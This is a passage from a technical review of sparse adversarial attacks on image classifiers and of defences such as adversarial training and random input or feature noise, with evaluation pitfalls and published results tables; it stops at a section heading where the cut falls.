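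Comparing attacks of different strength can also reveal a problem with a test. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises the original tests of a defence called Sabre, in which the model was more accurate after 100 steps of a gradient attack than after a single step of a simpler one. More steps should lower accuracy further, so the result suggested that the longer attack was not working. The original tests also included no adaptive or gradient-free attacks.

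Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some cases of gradient obfuscation do not show the usual warning signs. Their argument concerns defences that inject random noise into the network.

### Confirming success when the label is random

Noise in the input or the internal features can change the predicted label from one query to the next, so an attack that stops at the first wrong label can be recorded as a success even if it has made no progress. Suppose a model labels an image correctly 99% of the time, whatever the attacker does. The chance of at least one wrong label in N independent queries is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% after 100 queries and over 99% after 500.

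A defence can make a classifier mislabel images that nobody has attacked. Fu and colleagues selected 1,000 images that the undefended WideResNet classified correctly. When they added random noise to the input as a defence, the model mislabelled 2.6% of these images at the lower noise level and 4.2% at the higher one.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, study an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. If the model is correct with probability p on each query, it is correct on all N queries with probability pᴺ. They call this weakness the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

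Lucas and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on CIFAR-10, using a classifier that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts if the classifier used fresh noise each time, but did not change if it reused the same noise for every query. The attacker altered no pixels, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a sparse or dense attack. Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against attacks that search by sending queries.

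Whether one wrong label should count as a successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs only one mistake, so the tester should report how accuracy falls as the number of attempts grows. One wrong label is not enough for an attacker who needs an image that the model usually mislabels.

To check that the final image is reliably misclassified, the tester can submit it again, say 20 times, and count a success only if at least 11 of the labels are wrong. An image that the model mislabels 70% of the time passes this check with 95% probability, while one that it mislabels 30% of the time passes with less than 2%. The 20 queries must be new, because the attack stopped at the earlier query only when it returned a wrong label. If the image fails the check, the attack should continue with its remaining queries. The check is unnecessary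 when a defence randomises the scores but preserves the label, because the same image then always gets the same label.

### What a report on a sparse attack should state

A reader can interpret the result of a test only if the tester states how they obtained it.

| What to state | What the statement should cover |
|---|---|
| Pixel budget | The value of k, the image size, and whether k counts pixels or single colour values |
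| Query budget | The total per image, including queries spent on averaging, confirmation and restarts |
| Repeats per image | How often the attack submits each candidate, and how often the tester resubmits the final image |
| Knowledge of the defence | What the attacker knows, what remains secret, and how the tester changed the attack, if at all |
| Restarts | How many times the attack starts afresh on an image, and whether one success is enough |
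| Test images | How many there are, how the tester chose them, and whether the model classified them correctly beforehand |

Restarts can raise the success rate considerably. If each run on an image has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three runs will succeed 87.5% of the time, but the attacker may need three times as many queries. Repeating the whole experiment, unlike restarting the attack, shows how much the result varies by chance. Fu and colleagues ran each of their experiments once.

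A reported success rate may be based on fewer images than the test started with. Dashtbani and colleagues used 200 ImageNet images for their static test with BruSLeAttack, but the four success rates they report for their own defence all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 158. This suggests that they left out images the model had already misclassified. With 158 images and a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±8 percentage points.

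## Adversarial training

Most public adversarially trained models were trained on dense attacks, so sparse attacks change images in ways their training did not cover. Some of these models are still fairly robust to sparse attacks, while others are hardly robust at all.

### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss L, which grows as the model gives the true class a lower probability. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. For N training images xᵢ with changes δᵢ, the objective is

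min over θ of (1/N) Σ [ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ], with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The letter p stands for the norm, and the radius ε is the largest change allowed, measured in that norm. All changes within the radius form a ball. The altered colour values must also stay between 0 and 1.

The attack approximates the inner maximum, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so the trainer runs a few steps of a white-box attack on each batch of images before each adjustment. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), in which each step moves the image in a direction that raises the loss, then brings the change back into the ball if it has left. If the attack misses the worst changes, the model doesn't learn to withstand them.

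The norm used in adversarial training determines which changes the model is trained on. Images in an l-infinity ball with a radius of 8/255 can have slight shifts in every colour value, but not a pixel that has turned from black to white, while a small l0 ball allows the change to that one pixel but not the shifts across the whole image.

### Dense training against sparse attacks on ImageNet

Vo and colleagues ran BruSLeAttack and Sparse-RS, both unmodified, against an ordinary ResNet-50 and two versions trained on dense attacks, one in the l-infinity norm and one in the l2 norm. They used 500 correctly classified images and 5,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the accuracy under BruSLeAttack first and under Sparse-RS second.

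| Pixels changed | Undefended | l-infinity training | l2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.04%) | 24.0% / 33.6% | 42.2% / 43.8% | 88.4% / 89.8% |
| 40 (0.08%) | 6.8% / 13.2% | 24.4% / 26.8% | 79.2% / 81.2% |
| 60 (0.12%) | 2.6% / 7.6% | 18.4% / 19.0% | 73.8% / 75.8% |
| 80 (0.16%) | 1.0% / 5.2% | 14.8% / 16.6% | 69.2% / 71.4% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.0% / 4.6% | 11.8% / 12.2% | 66.4% / 68.4% |

The attacks appear to be untargeted, since the Sparse-RS figures for the undefended model match the paper's separate untargeted test to the decimal. The BruSLeAttack figures differ slightly. With 20 pixels, the separate test gives a success rate of 72.4%, which implies an accuracy of 27.6% instead of 24.0%. This difference is far too small to affect the comparison between the two trained models, which are 55 percentage points apart at 100 pixels.

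Multiplying these figures by each model's accuracy on unaltered images gives an estimate for all images, provided the 500 images are typical of those the model classifies correctly.

| Model | Unaltered images | After BruSLeAttack, 20 pixels | After BruSLeAttack, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.15% | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| l-infinity training | 62.42% | 26.3% | 7.4% |
| l2 training | 57.9% | 51.2% | 38.4% |

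Adversarial training with l-infinity perturbations lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 14 points and raises accuracy under a 100-pixel attack by fewer than 7, while l2 training lowers ordinary accuracy by 18 points and raises accuracy under the same attack by almost 38.

### Why the training norm matters

One possible explanation is that the l2 ball contains some sparse changes and the l-infinity ball contains none. Turning a pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, so changing n pixels this way gives an l2 length of √(3n). Vo and colleagues took the two models from a public library and do not state their training radii. If the radii were 3 for l2 and 4/255 for l-infinity, the l2 ball would contain full-range changes to as many as three pixels, because √(3 × 3) = 3, while the l-infinity ball would contain no full-range changes.

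The l2 model's advantage would come from training against attacks that can concentrate their change in a few places, which the l2 ball allows. It would not come from training on larger changes overall, because shifting all 150,528 colour values by 4/255 gives an l2 length of about 6.1, twice the assumed l2 radius.

This explanation is incomplete, because the changes in the test lie far outside both balls. A full-range change to 100 pixels has an l2 length of 17.3, almost six times the assumed radius. Real pixels are rarely pure black or white, so changing them to random extreme colours usually makes a smaller difference, but the length for 100 pixels would still typically be about 9 to 12. The l2 model must therefore have learned something that carries over to changes much larger than those it was trained on.

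CIFAR-10 models with known radii allow a better test. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) used sparse-AutoAttack, the combination of white-box and black-box attacks mentioned earlier, on four l-infinity models, four l2 models and two l1 models. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the colour values. A full-range change to one pixel has an l1 length of 3, so an l1 ball of radius 12 allows such changes to at most four pixels. The accuracies are for all test images.

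| Training norm and radius | Full-range pixels that fit | Accuracy, 10 pixels changed | Accuracy, 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 0 | 22.6–25.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| l2, 0.5 | 0 | 30.6–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| l1, 12 | 4 | 43.2–45.9% | 16.8–16.9% |

The l1 models do best at 20 pixels, as the explanation predicts. But the l2 models beat the l-infinity models at 10 pixels, although neither the l2 ball nor the l-infinity ball allows even one full-range pixel change. Counting full-range changes is therefore too crude. A better measure may be how far a single pixel can move, which is 0.5 in this l2 ball and 0.054 in the l-infinity ball.

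The networks and training data also vary between models, which explains some of the difference between the rows. The PORT training method appears in both norms with the same network. Its l2 version does better than its l-infinity version at 10 pixels (30.6% against 25.0%) but worse at 20 (4.9% against 6.7%). On CIFAR-10, then, l2 training has only a modest advantage over l-infinity training, and that advantage may vanish as the pixel budget grows. The much larger gap on ImageNet may be partly due to a larger l2 radius, or to the attacks, since Vo and colleagues tested the adversarially trained models only with black-box searches.

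#### Other tests of densely trained models

Vo and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 models, including an l2 and an l-infinity model from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They used 1,000 correctly classified images and 500 queries. When BruSLeAttack changed 4 pixels, accuracy was 24.2% without a defence, 65.0% after l-infinity training, 84.2% after l2 training and 85.8% after l1 training. With 16 pixels, the figures were 0.6%, 26.4%, 43.8% and 55.9%, in the same order. The norms rank as they did in the tests by Zhong and Liu, but the accuracies are higher, partly because 500 queries is a small number and partly because the test excluded images the model already misclassified.

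Vo and colleagues suggest that l1 training helps because the l1 ball encloses sparse changes, but it encloses only the small ones. A change to 16 pixels can have an l1 length of 48, four times the radius of 12 that Zhong and Liu list for this training method.

Croce and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 models, one adversarially trained against l2 perturbations and one against l1, using Sparse-RS with a budget of 24. When the budget counted pixels, the l2 and l1 models classified 14.3% and 19.0% of all test images correctly, respectively. When it counted single colour values, they classified 36.6% and 61.7% correctly, so the l1 model's lead grew from about 5 points to 25. This is consistent with the l1 size of the perturbations. Changing 24 colour values gives an l1 length of at most 24, while changing 24 whole pixels can give 72, much further from the perturbations used to train the l1 model.

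The same test shows that a weak attack can make an adversarially trained model look more robust than it is. PGD₀, the gradient-based sparse attack that did poorly with estimated gradients, had exact gradients here and still left the l2 model with an accuracy of 31.3%. Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the model's accuracy to less than half that.

### Training on sparse changes

The obvious remedy is to train on sparse changes directly, but this needs an attack that is both strong and fast. Sparse-RS is too slow because it often needs hundreds of queries per image, and training attacks every image again in each pass through the data. Zhong and Liu report that training with 20 iterations of Sparse-RS gave poor results. Gradient attacks are faster, but to satisfy the l0 constraint, PGD₀ must discard all but k of its changed pixels after each step, which can undo most of the step's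 progress.

Sparse-PGD, the attack that Zhong and Liu propose, separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. It writes the change as

δ = p · m,

where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel and m is a mask with a 1 at the k pixels that the attack actually changes and a 0 elsewhere. A gradient cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones in small steps, so the attack also keeps a continuous score for each pixel. One iteration works as follows:

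1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the current attacked image.
2. Move the proposed colours by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and keep them within the valid range.
3. Raise or lower each pixel's score according to how much the gradient suggests the loss would rise if that pixel were in the mask.
4. Put the k pixels with the highest scores in the mask.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations and the attack still fails, replace all the scores with random ones.

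Suppose k = 2 and four pixels have scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.3 and −1.0, so the mask contains the first two. If a gradient step changes the scores to 1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.9, the third pixel replaces the second. If the third had risen only to 0.35 while the second stayed at 0.4, the mask would not have changed. Many small steps leave the mask unchanged, so the attack needs the random restart in step 5.

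Step 2 can update the colours using either of two gradients. The sparse gradient is zero outside the mask, so it updates only the k pixels in use. The unprojected gradient replaces the mask with a smooth weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, so it also updates the colours of pixels the attack might use later. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, which these positive weights don't change, so every pixel's colours move by the same amount. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions succeed on different images, so they run both.

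They also measured how each part of the attack affects its strength, using the sparse gradient and changing 20 pixels per image against an l1-trained CIFAR-10 model. Plain PGD₀ reduced the model's accuracy to 49.4%. Separating the colours from the mask weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random restarts lowered it further to 18.1%.

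#### The models sAT and sTRADES

Zhong and Liu trained two kinds of model, sAT and sTRADES, with 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD per batch. sAT is trained on the attacked images alone. sTRADES uses an earlier training loss called TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with a penalty for giving the attacked image different class probabilities.

Zhong and Liu best defended a CIFAR-10 model against changes to 20 pixels by training it on changes to 120. The resulting sTRADES model kept an accuracy of 61.7% under sparse-AutoAttack, compared with 34.0% when the training budget was 20 pixels and 55.5% when it was 200. Choosing at random between the sparse and unprojected gradients for each batch also helped. Accuracy was 41.5% when training always used the sparse gradient and 39.4% when it always used the unprojected one.

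### Failures that only one kind of attack finds

Sparse-AutoAttack runs the two versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so the final accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly after all three. Zhong and Liu ran it on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with 20 changed pixels. The table shows some of their models.

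| Model | Unaltered images | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity (PORT) | 84.6% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| l2 (PORT) | 89.8% | 10.5% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| l1 (l1-APGD) | 80.7% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| l0, trained with PGD₀ and TRADES | 90.0% | 4.9% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.5% |
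| l0, sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% |
| l0, sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.8% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.7% |

Against the l1 and l2 models, the gradient attacks find failures that Sparse-RS misses. A black-box test alone would put the l1 model's accuracy under attack at 25.0%, when it is at most 16.9%. The gap is larger on traffic-sign images, where a model trained with PGD₀ kept an accuracy of 37.6% under Sparse-RS with 600 changed pixels, but 0.0% under either version of Sparse-PGD.

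Against the models trained on sparse changes, the order is reversed, and Sparse-RS is stronger than the gradient attacks. sAT keeps an accuracy of about 75% under gradient attacks, more than twice its accuracy under Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking, a problem similar to the obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues found. The models have learned to resist the attack used in their training better than sparse changes in general. The model trained with PGD₀ and TRADES has the same problem, with an accuracy of 61.1% under PGD₀ and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

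Almost all the evidence that sAT and sTRADES fail comes from one random search, Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu tuned it to make it stronger, but report that its success rate was still rising at 10,000 iterations. The 61.7% accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a better search could lower it.

### Patches as a check on the sparse results

The same paper gives evidence that the bound is loose. Zhong and Liu also tested their models against structured attacks, which may change pixels only within certain shapes, such as a row or a square patch. They extended both Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS to handle these shapes.

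Two patches of 10 by 10 pixels cover at most 200 pixels, so every successful attack with two such patches is also a valid sparse attack with k = 200. The model's accuracy against scattered changes to 200 pixels therefore cannot be higher than its accuracy against the patches, yet the measured accuracy is higher. The tests on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, used 500 images.

| Model | Attack | Most pixels changed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, two patches |
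|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | Sparse-AutoAttack | 20 scattered, 18 in patches | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | Sparse-AutoAttack | 200 | 61.2% | 10.0% |
| sAT, ImageNet-100 | Sparse-RS alone | 200 | 61.4% | 27.8% |

Both columns report the same accuracies on unaltered images, which suggests that they come from the same trained models. If so, the ImageNet-100 model classifies at most about 10% of images correctly when an attacker may change 200 pixels, and the attack on scattered pixels missed most of the failures. Zhong and Liu present the patch results as evidence that robustness does not carry over to shapes the model has not seen in training. The results also lower the upper bound on the model's robustness to the scattered changes it was trained on.

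The patches probably succeed because they make the search easier. There are about a billion ways to place two 10-by-10 patches on a 224-by-224-pixel image, and more than 10⁵⁶⁰ ways to choose 200 separate pixels. A patch can also cover a whole detail, such as an eye or a wheel, which would take a long time for a search that moves pixels one at a time. The last row matters most for black-box attackers, because they can restrict Sparse-RS to patches without access to the weights. Against this model, that restriction cut the accuracy by more than half.

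Training a classifier on adversarial patches helps it resist them. An ImageNet-100 model trained on two 10-by-10 patches kept an accuracy of 35.8% against that shape, and the equivalent CIFAR-10 model kept 72.3%. But an attacker can choose another shape, so a test of robustness to changes in any k pixels should include several shapes.

### Training with a single attack step

Twenty attack steps per batch make training slow, so Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried using one. When they only reduced the number of steps, accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

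The collapse of sAT is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One such model correctly classified 90.4% of images after the one-step attack but only 77.5% of unaltered images. It had apparently learned to recognise the attack and use it to identify the correct class.

In dense training, this kind of overfitting arises because the one-step attack makes changes of the wrong size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also held for sparse training by scaling the one-step changes down to between 10% and 80% of their strength. The model's accuracy against these scaled changes never fell below 69.1%, although sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, so adjusting the size of its changes could not fix the problem.

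#### Why sparse training is unstable

A small adjustment to the weights can move the most damaging sparse attack to entirely different pixels. The training signal then changes abruptly. Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst changes to an image under two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The gradients of the adversarial loss then differ by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B, where B = C‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 4D.

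The constants A, C and D describe how smoothly the network responds to changes in its weights and input. The first term shrinks to zero as the two sets of weights approach each other, but B does not, so the gradient can jump.

The distance between δ₁ and δ₂ can be much larger in sparse training. At the radii that Zhong and colleagues list as usual for CIFAR-10, two attacks that each change 120 pixels can be up to 26.8 apart in l2 distance, compared with at most 6.9 for l1 training, 3.5 for l-infinity training and 1.0 for l2 training. These upper bounds do not prove that the jumps happen, but measurements of the loss support the argument. The loss curved more sharply in sparse training than in the other three kinds, even when the attack changed only one pixel.

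Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. First, they mix the loss on the unaltered image with the loss on the attacked one, weighting them 1 − α and α. This shrinks the jump term to αC‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + 2(1 + α)D. Second, they use soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes (for example, 90% cat, 7% dog and 3% fox). TRADES already does both, because it uses the model's prediction on the unaltered image as the soft label for the attacked one. Self-adaptive training, an existing method, builds soft labels from an average of the model's past predictions.

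The table gives accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack for one-step training on CIFAR-10, again with 20 changed pixels. The last column is for training that also adds random noise to the images.

| One-step method | Alone | With self-adaptive training | With self-adaptive training and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Mixed loss | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| sTRADES | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
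| sTRADES, with the attack also using the TRADES penalty | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The mixed loss does little by itself, while soft labels prevent the collapse. The best combination reaches 63.0%, slightly more than the 61.7% of the original 20-step sTRADES. Adding the same improvements to the 20-step version raises its result to 65.5%.

There is also some reason to trust the one-step figure more than the original one. The new model's accuracy was 65.4% under Sparse-RS, and 67.2% and 67.7% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD. For the original sTRADES, accuracy under random search and accuracy under gradient attacks differed by at least 20 points. The closer agreement suggests that the gradient is less misleading in the new model. But all these figures come from attacks on scattered pixels, and patches might lower them too. Zhong and colleagues leave structured changes to future work.

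### The cost in computing time and accuracy

On a single graphics card, 20-step training on CIFAR-10 took Zhong and colleagues between 5 hours 16 minutes and 5 hours 30 minutes, and the best one-step method took 50 minutes. On ImageNet-100, 20-step training with sAT took 325 hours, or almost two weeks, and one-step training took 44 to 56 hours. The full ImageNet has ten times as many classes, so if training time grew in proportion, 20-step training would take about 135 days on the same card. This may help to explain why the sparse training results don't go beyond ImageNet-100.

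Testing is also slow. In Zhong and Liu's tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes against sTRADES, while Sparse-RS alone took 59. CornerSearch, which first ranks every pixel, took about ten hours.

The loss of accuracy on unaltered images varies widely. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network classifies 93.9% of them correctly, the l1 models 76.2% and 80.7%, and sTRADES 89.8%. The best one-step model is slightly more robust than sTRADES, but its accuracy is more than 7 points lower, at 82.5%. On ImageNet-100, sAT scores 86.2% and the undefended model 83.0%. With only 500 test images, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a large loss.

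Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose every error is equally harmful and attackers change 100 pixels with up to 5,000 queries. By the ImageNet estimates above, the l2-trained ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only if attackers target at least a third of all images. For sTRADES on CIFAR-10, with the lower accuracy of 46.7% from the patch test, the threshold is about 8%. The threshold would be lower for an operator who receives few attacks but suffers badly from each, because errors on attacked images would count for more.

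## Random noise in the input and in the features

A defender can add a little random noise each time someone submits an image. This needs very little computation and no retraining. The noise rarely affects ordinary users, who submit each picture once, but it interferes with attackers, who have to compare the scores of thousands of nearly identical images.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) proposed adding small random noise to the input, a method it called Small Noise Defense. Later tests mostly use the version from *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), known as RND. RND replaces every submitted image x with x + νv, where v contains a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution for each colour value and ν sets the strength of the noise. A common setting is ν = 0.02 for colour values between 0 and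 1, which typically shifts each value by about 5 steps out of 255.

### How noise reverses a decision

Each candidate in an attack gets different random noise, so the attacker cannot tell whether a lower margin comes from better pixels or from the noise. In a made-up example, the noise gives the returned margin a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Image submitted | True margin | Shift from noise | Returned margin | Stored margin to beat | Decision |
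|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current candidate | 0.35 | +0.01 | 0.36 | none | stored |
| Candidate A | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.30 | 0.36 | accepted, although worse |
| Candidate B | 0.33 | +0.01 | 0.34 | 0.30 | rejected, although better than A |

After the first mistake, the attack holds a candidate with a true margin of 0.38 but a stored margin of 0.30. It would then have only a 27% chance of accepting another candidate as good as B, because noise would have to lower that candidate's measured margin by more than 0.03. If the attack measured A again before each comparison, it would choose correctly 76% of the time, but it would need an extra query per step.

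### The ratio of noise to step size

Qin and colleagues argue that the defence depends on the ratio ν/μ, where μ is the size of the change that the attacker makes to test a direction. For attacks that estimate gradients, they derive an upper bound on the expected number of queries, which is proportional to

(ν/μ + √2/2)².

The bound is about 6 times higher than with no noise when the noise equals the step, 15 times higher when the noise is twice the step, and 229 times higher when the noise is ten times the step.

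An attacker can counter the noise by taking larger steps when estimating the gradient. When Qin and colleagues set both the noise size ν and the step size μ to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the gradient-estimating attack NES almost never failed. They say that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated how well small noise defends because it ignored this option. But large steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

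Sparse attacks use random search, for which Qin and colleagues have a separate result. Let h be the true change in the margin, d the number of colour values and L the fastest rate at which the margin can change. The probability that noise reverses the sign of the change is at most

2Lν√d / |h|.

This bound limits how often the defence can mislead an attacker, but doesn't guarantee that it misleads them at all. It is also too loose to be informative about most sparse attacks on ImageNet. With ν = 0.02, the numerator is 15.5L. Swapping s pixels alters 2s of them, so the image moves by at most √(6s) and |h| is at most L√(6s). The bound is therefore above 100% for any swap of up to 40 pixels.

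A sparse attacker also has less room to increase the step size, because the new pixels already have extreme colours. The attacker can swap more pixels at a time, but a larger swap is more likely to discard useful pixels.

### Noise inside the network

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence, RFD, that adds the noise to the internal features instead. RFD adds fresh Gaussian noise to the output h(x) of a chosen layer before passing it to the next layer. The defender can do this at one layer or several.

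Their analysis compares how strongly the margin responds to the features and to the input. Let G be the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the features, divided by its length with respect to the input. If the margin responds linearly and the attacker's test changes are Gaussian, the chance of a wrong decision works out at

(1/π) · arctan(√2 · G · ν/μ),

with ν and μ as standard deviations. For noise in the input, G is 1. The attacker then decides wrongly 4.5% of the time if the noise is a tenth of the step, 30% if they are equal and 48% if the noise is ten times the step. More noise can never push the error rate above 50%, which is the rate for tossing a coin.

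The same noise confuses an attack more at a layer with a larger G. Nguyen and colleagues also found that G rose when they moved images one step towards misclassification, so the defence may get stronger as an attack proceeds. But the layer with the larger G is not always the better place to add noise. On VGG-19, layer 15 had a larger feature gradient than layer 1 (1.71 against 1.32), yet accuracy under the dense Square Attack was lower with noise at layer 15 (50.6% against 56.7%).

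#### Setting the strength for each model

Layers differ in the scale of their values, so no single noise level suits every network. Nguyen and colleagues choose the noise level that lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about an amount set in advance, which is 1 or 2 percentage points on ImageNet and 2 or 4 on CIFAR-10. When Dashtbani and colleagues tested RFD, they used a noise level of 0.35 for VGG-16 and 2.5 for ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by 2.99 points on VGG-16, despite the lower noise level, and by 0.64 points on ResNet-18.

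Matching the loss of accuracy also allows a fair comparison between input noise and feature noise. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after 10,000 queries of the unmodified Square Attack, a dense attack, when each defence is allowed to lose about 2 points of accuracy. The figures appear to cover all test images, including those the model mislabelled before the attack.

| Model | No defence | Input noise | Feature noise |
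|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| VGG-19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.0% | 60.9% | 62.9% |

Feature noise does slightly better overall than input noise, but the choice of network matters much more. With an allowed loss of 1 point, input noise did better than feature noise on ResNet-50 (39.5% against 36.0%) but much worse on VGG-19 (6.9% against 21.6%).

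Either kind of noise can change the predicted label, so it also hampers attackers who see only labels. Under the dense decision-based attack SignFlip on CIFAR-10, VGG-19's accuracy was 6.4% without a defence, 86.0% with input noise and 76.5% with feature noise.

### Sparse attacks on a noisy model

Vo and colleagues ran Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack against a ResNet-50 with RND, using the same ImageNet protocol and 5,000-query budget as for the adversarially trained models.

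| Pixels changed | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack | Gap with RND | Gap with l2 training | Gap with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.04%) | 90.8% | 85.0% | 5.8 | 1.4 | 9.6 |
| 40 (0.08%) | 82.2% | 72.6% | 9.6 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 60 (0.12%) | 73.6% | 61.0% | 12.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 80 (0.16%) | 64.8% | 51.4% | 13.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 (0.2%) | 56.8% | 42.6% | 14.2 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The accuracies are for the RND model, and the gaps are in percentage points. How RND compares with l2 adversarial training depends on the attack. Under Sparse-RS with 20 or 40 pixels, RND looks as good as l2 adversarial training, which kept accuracies of 89.8% and 81.2%. Under BruSLeAttack, RND is worse at every pixel budget, and its accuracy is almost 24 points lower with 100 pixels.

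Noise must protect the network mostly by making adversarial examples harder to find. Without noise, the same network is only 1.0% accurate when BruSLeAttack changes 100 pixels, so successful changes exist for nearly every image. Noise might undo some that only just cross the decision boundary, but probably not enough to explain the 42.6% accuracy with noise.

#### What the test leaves out

This was a static test. In the published pseudocode, BruSLeAttack submits each candidate once and stops as soon as one query returns a label that meets the attack's goal. The paper and its appendices do not describe any averaging or any check on the final image, and they do not state the noise strength.

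RND probably looks better than it is because it was tested without averaging over repeated queries. An attacker who queried each candidate five times and averaged the results could try about 1,000 candidates with a budget of 5,000 queries. Against the undefended model, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 92.2% of images with 100 pixels and 1,000 queries. If averaging five queries removed the noise entirely, accuracy under attack would be about 8% instead of 42.6%. Averaging would only reduce the noise's standard deviation by a factor of 2.2, so accuracy would be higher than 8%, but nobody seems to have measured it.

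Omitting a final check has the opposite effect, because a chance mislabelling can then count as a success. If noise flips the label on one query in 10,000, an attack with 5,000 queries has a 39% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Such flips cannot be very common with 20 pixels, since Sparse-RS recorded successes on only 9.2% of images there. They may be more common with 100 pixels, because the attack brings more images close to the decision boundary.

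#### Why BruSLeAttack copes better

The tests of BruSLeAttack's components all used undefended models, so any explanation for its larger lead against RND is conjecture. The lead may come from BruSLeAttack's record of past swaps, which Sparse-RS lacks. A single noisy comparison provides little information about a pixel, but the record combines many comparisons, so some errors may cancel out. However, wrong rejections also add misleading credit to the record.

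The size of the swaps may matter too. With 100 pixels and its intended schedule, BruSLeAttack replaces about 7 pixels per swap at query 1,000 and 4 at query 3,000. Sparse-RS replaces 3 at query 1,000 and 2 at query 3,000 if its usual settings apply. Larger swaps tend to change the margin more, which makes their effect easier to detect despite the noise. BruSLeAttack also favours pixels whose colour will change a lot, which should help in the same way.

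Starting from the best of ten random masks should handicap BruSLeAttack, because if the ten were equally good, noise alone would make the chosen mask's stored loss about 1.5 standard deviations too low. To separate these effects, a tester could run BruSLeAttack against RND with the record switched off, then with smaller swaps.

#### A conflicting result on CIFAR-10

Javeri and colleagues found that input noise of 0.01 did not protect a CIFAR-10 model against an unmodified BruSLeAttack. With 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 82.9% of images with noise and 79.78% without. The increase could be due to chance, or some successes could be momentary label flips. The same noise greatly weakened some dense attacks, cutting the success rate of the l2 version of Bandit, which estimates gradients, from 82.68% to 11.63%.

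The theory suggests that this contrast arises because Bandit probes the model with small changes, which the noise can drown out, while a sparse attack pushes whole pixels to extreme colours. That difference doesn't explain why RND worked so much better on ImageNet, and neither paper tests the possible reasons. Vo and colleagues may have used stronger noise. Image size could also play a part, because one pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.002% of an ImageNet image, so each swap may have a smaller effect relative to noise across the whole picture.

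### What happened when the defenders tried averaging

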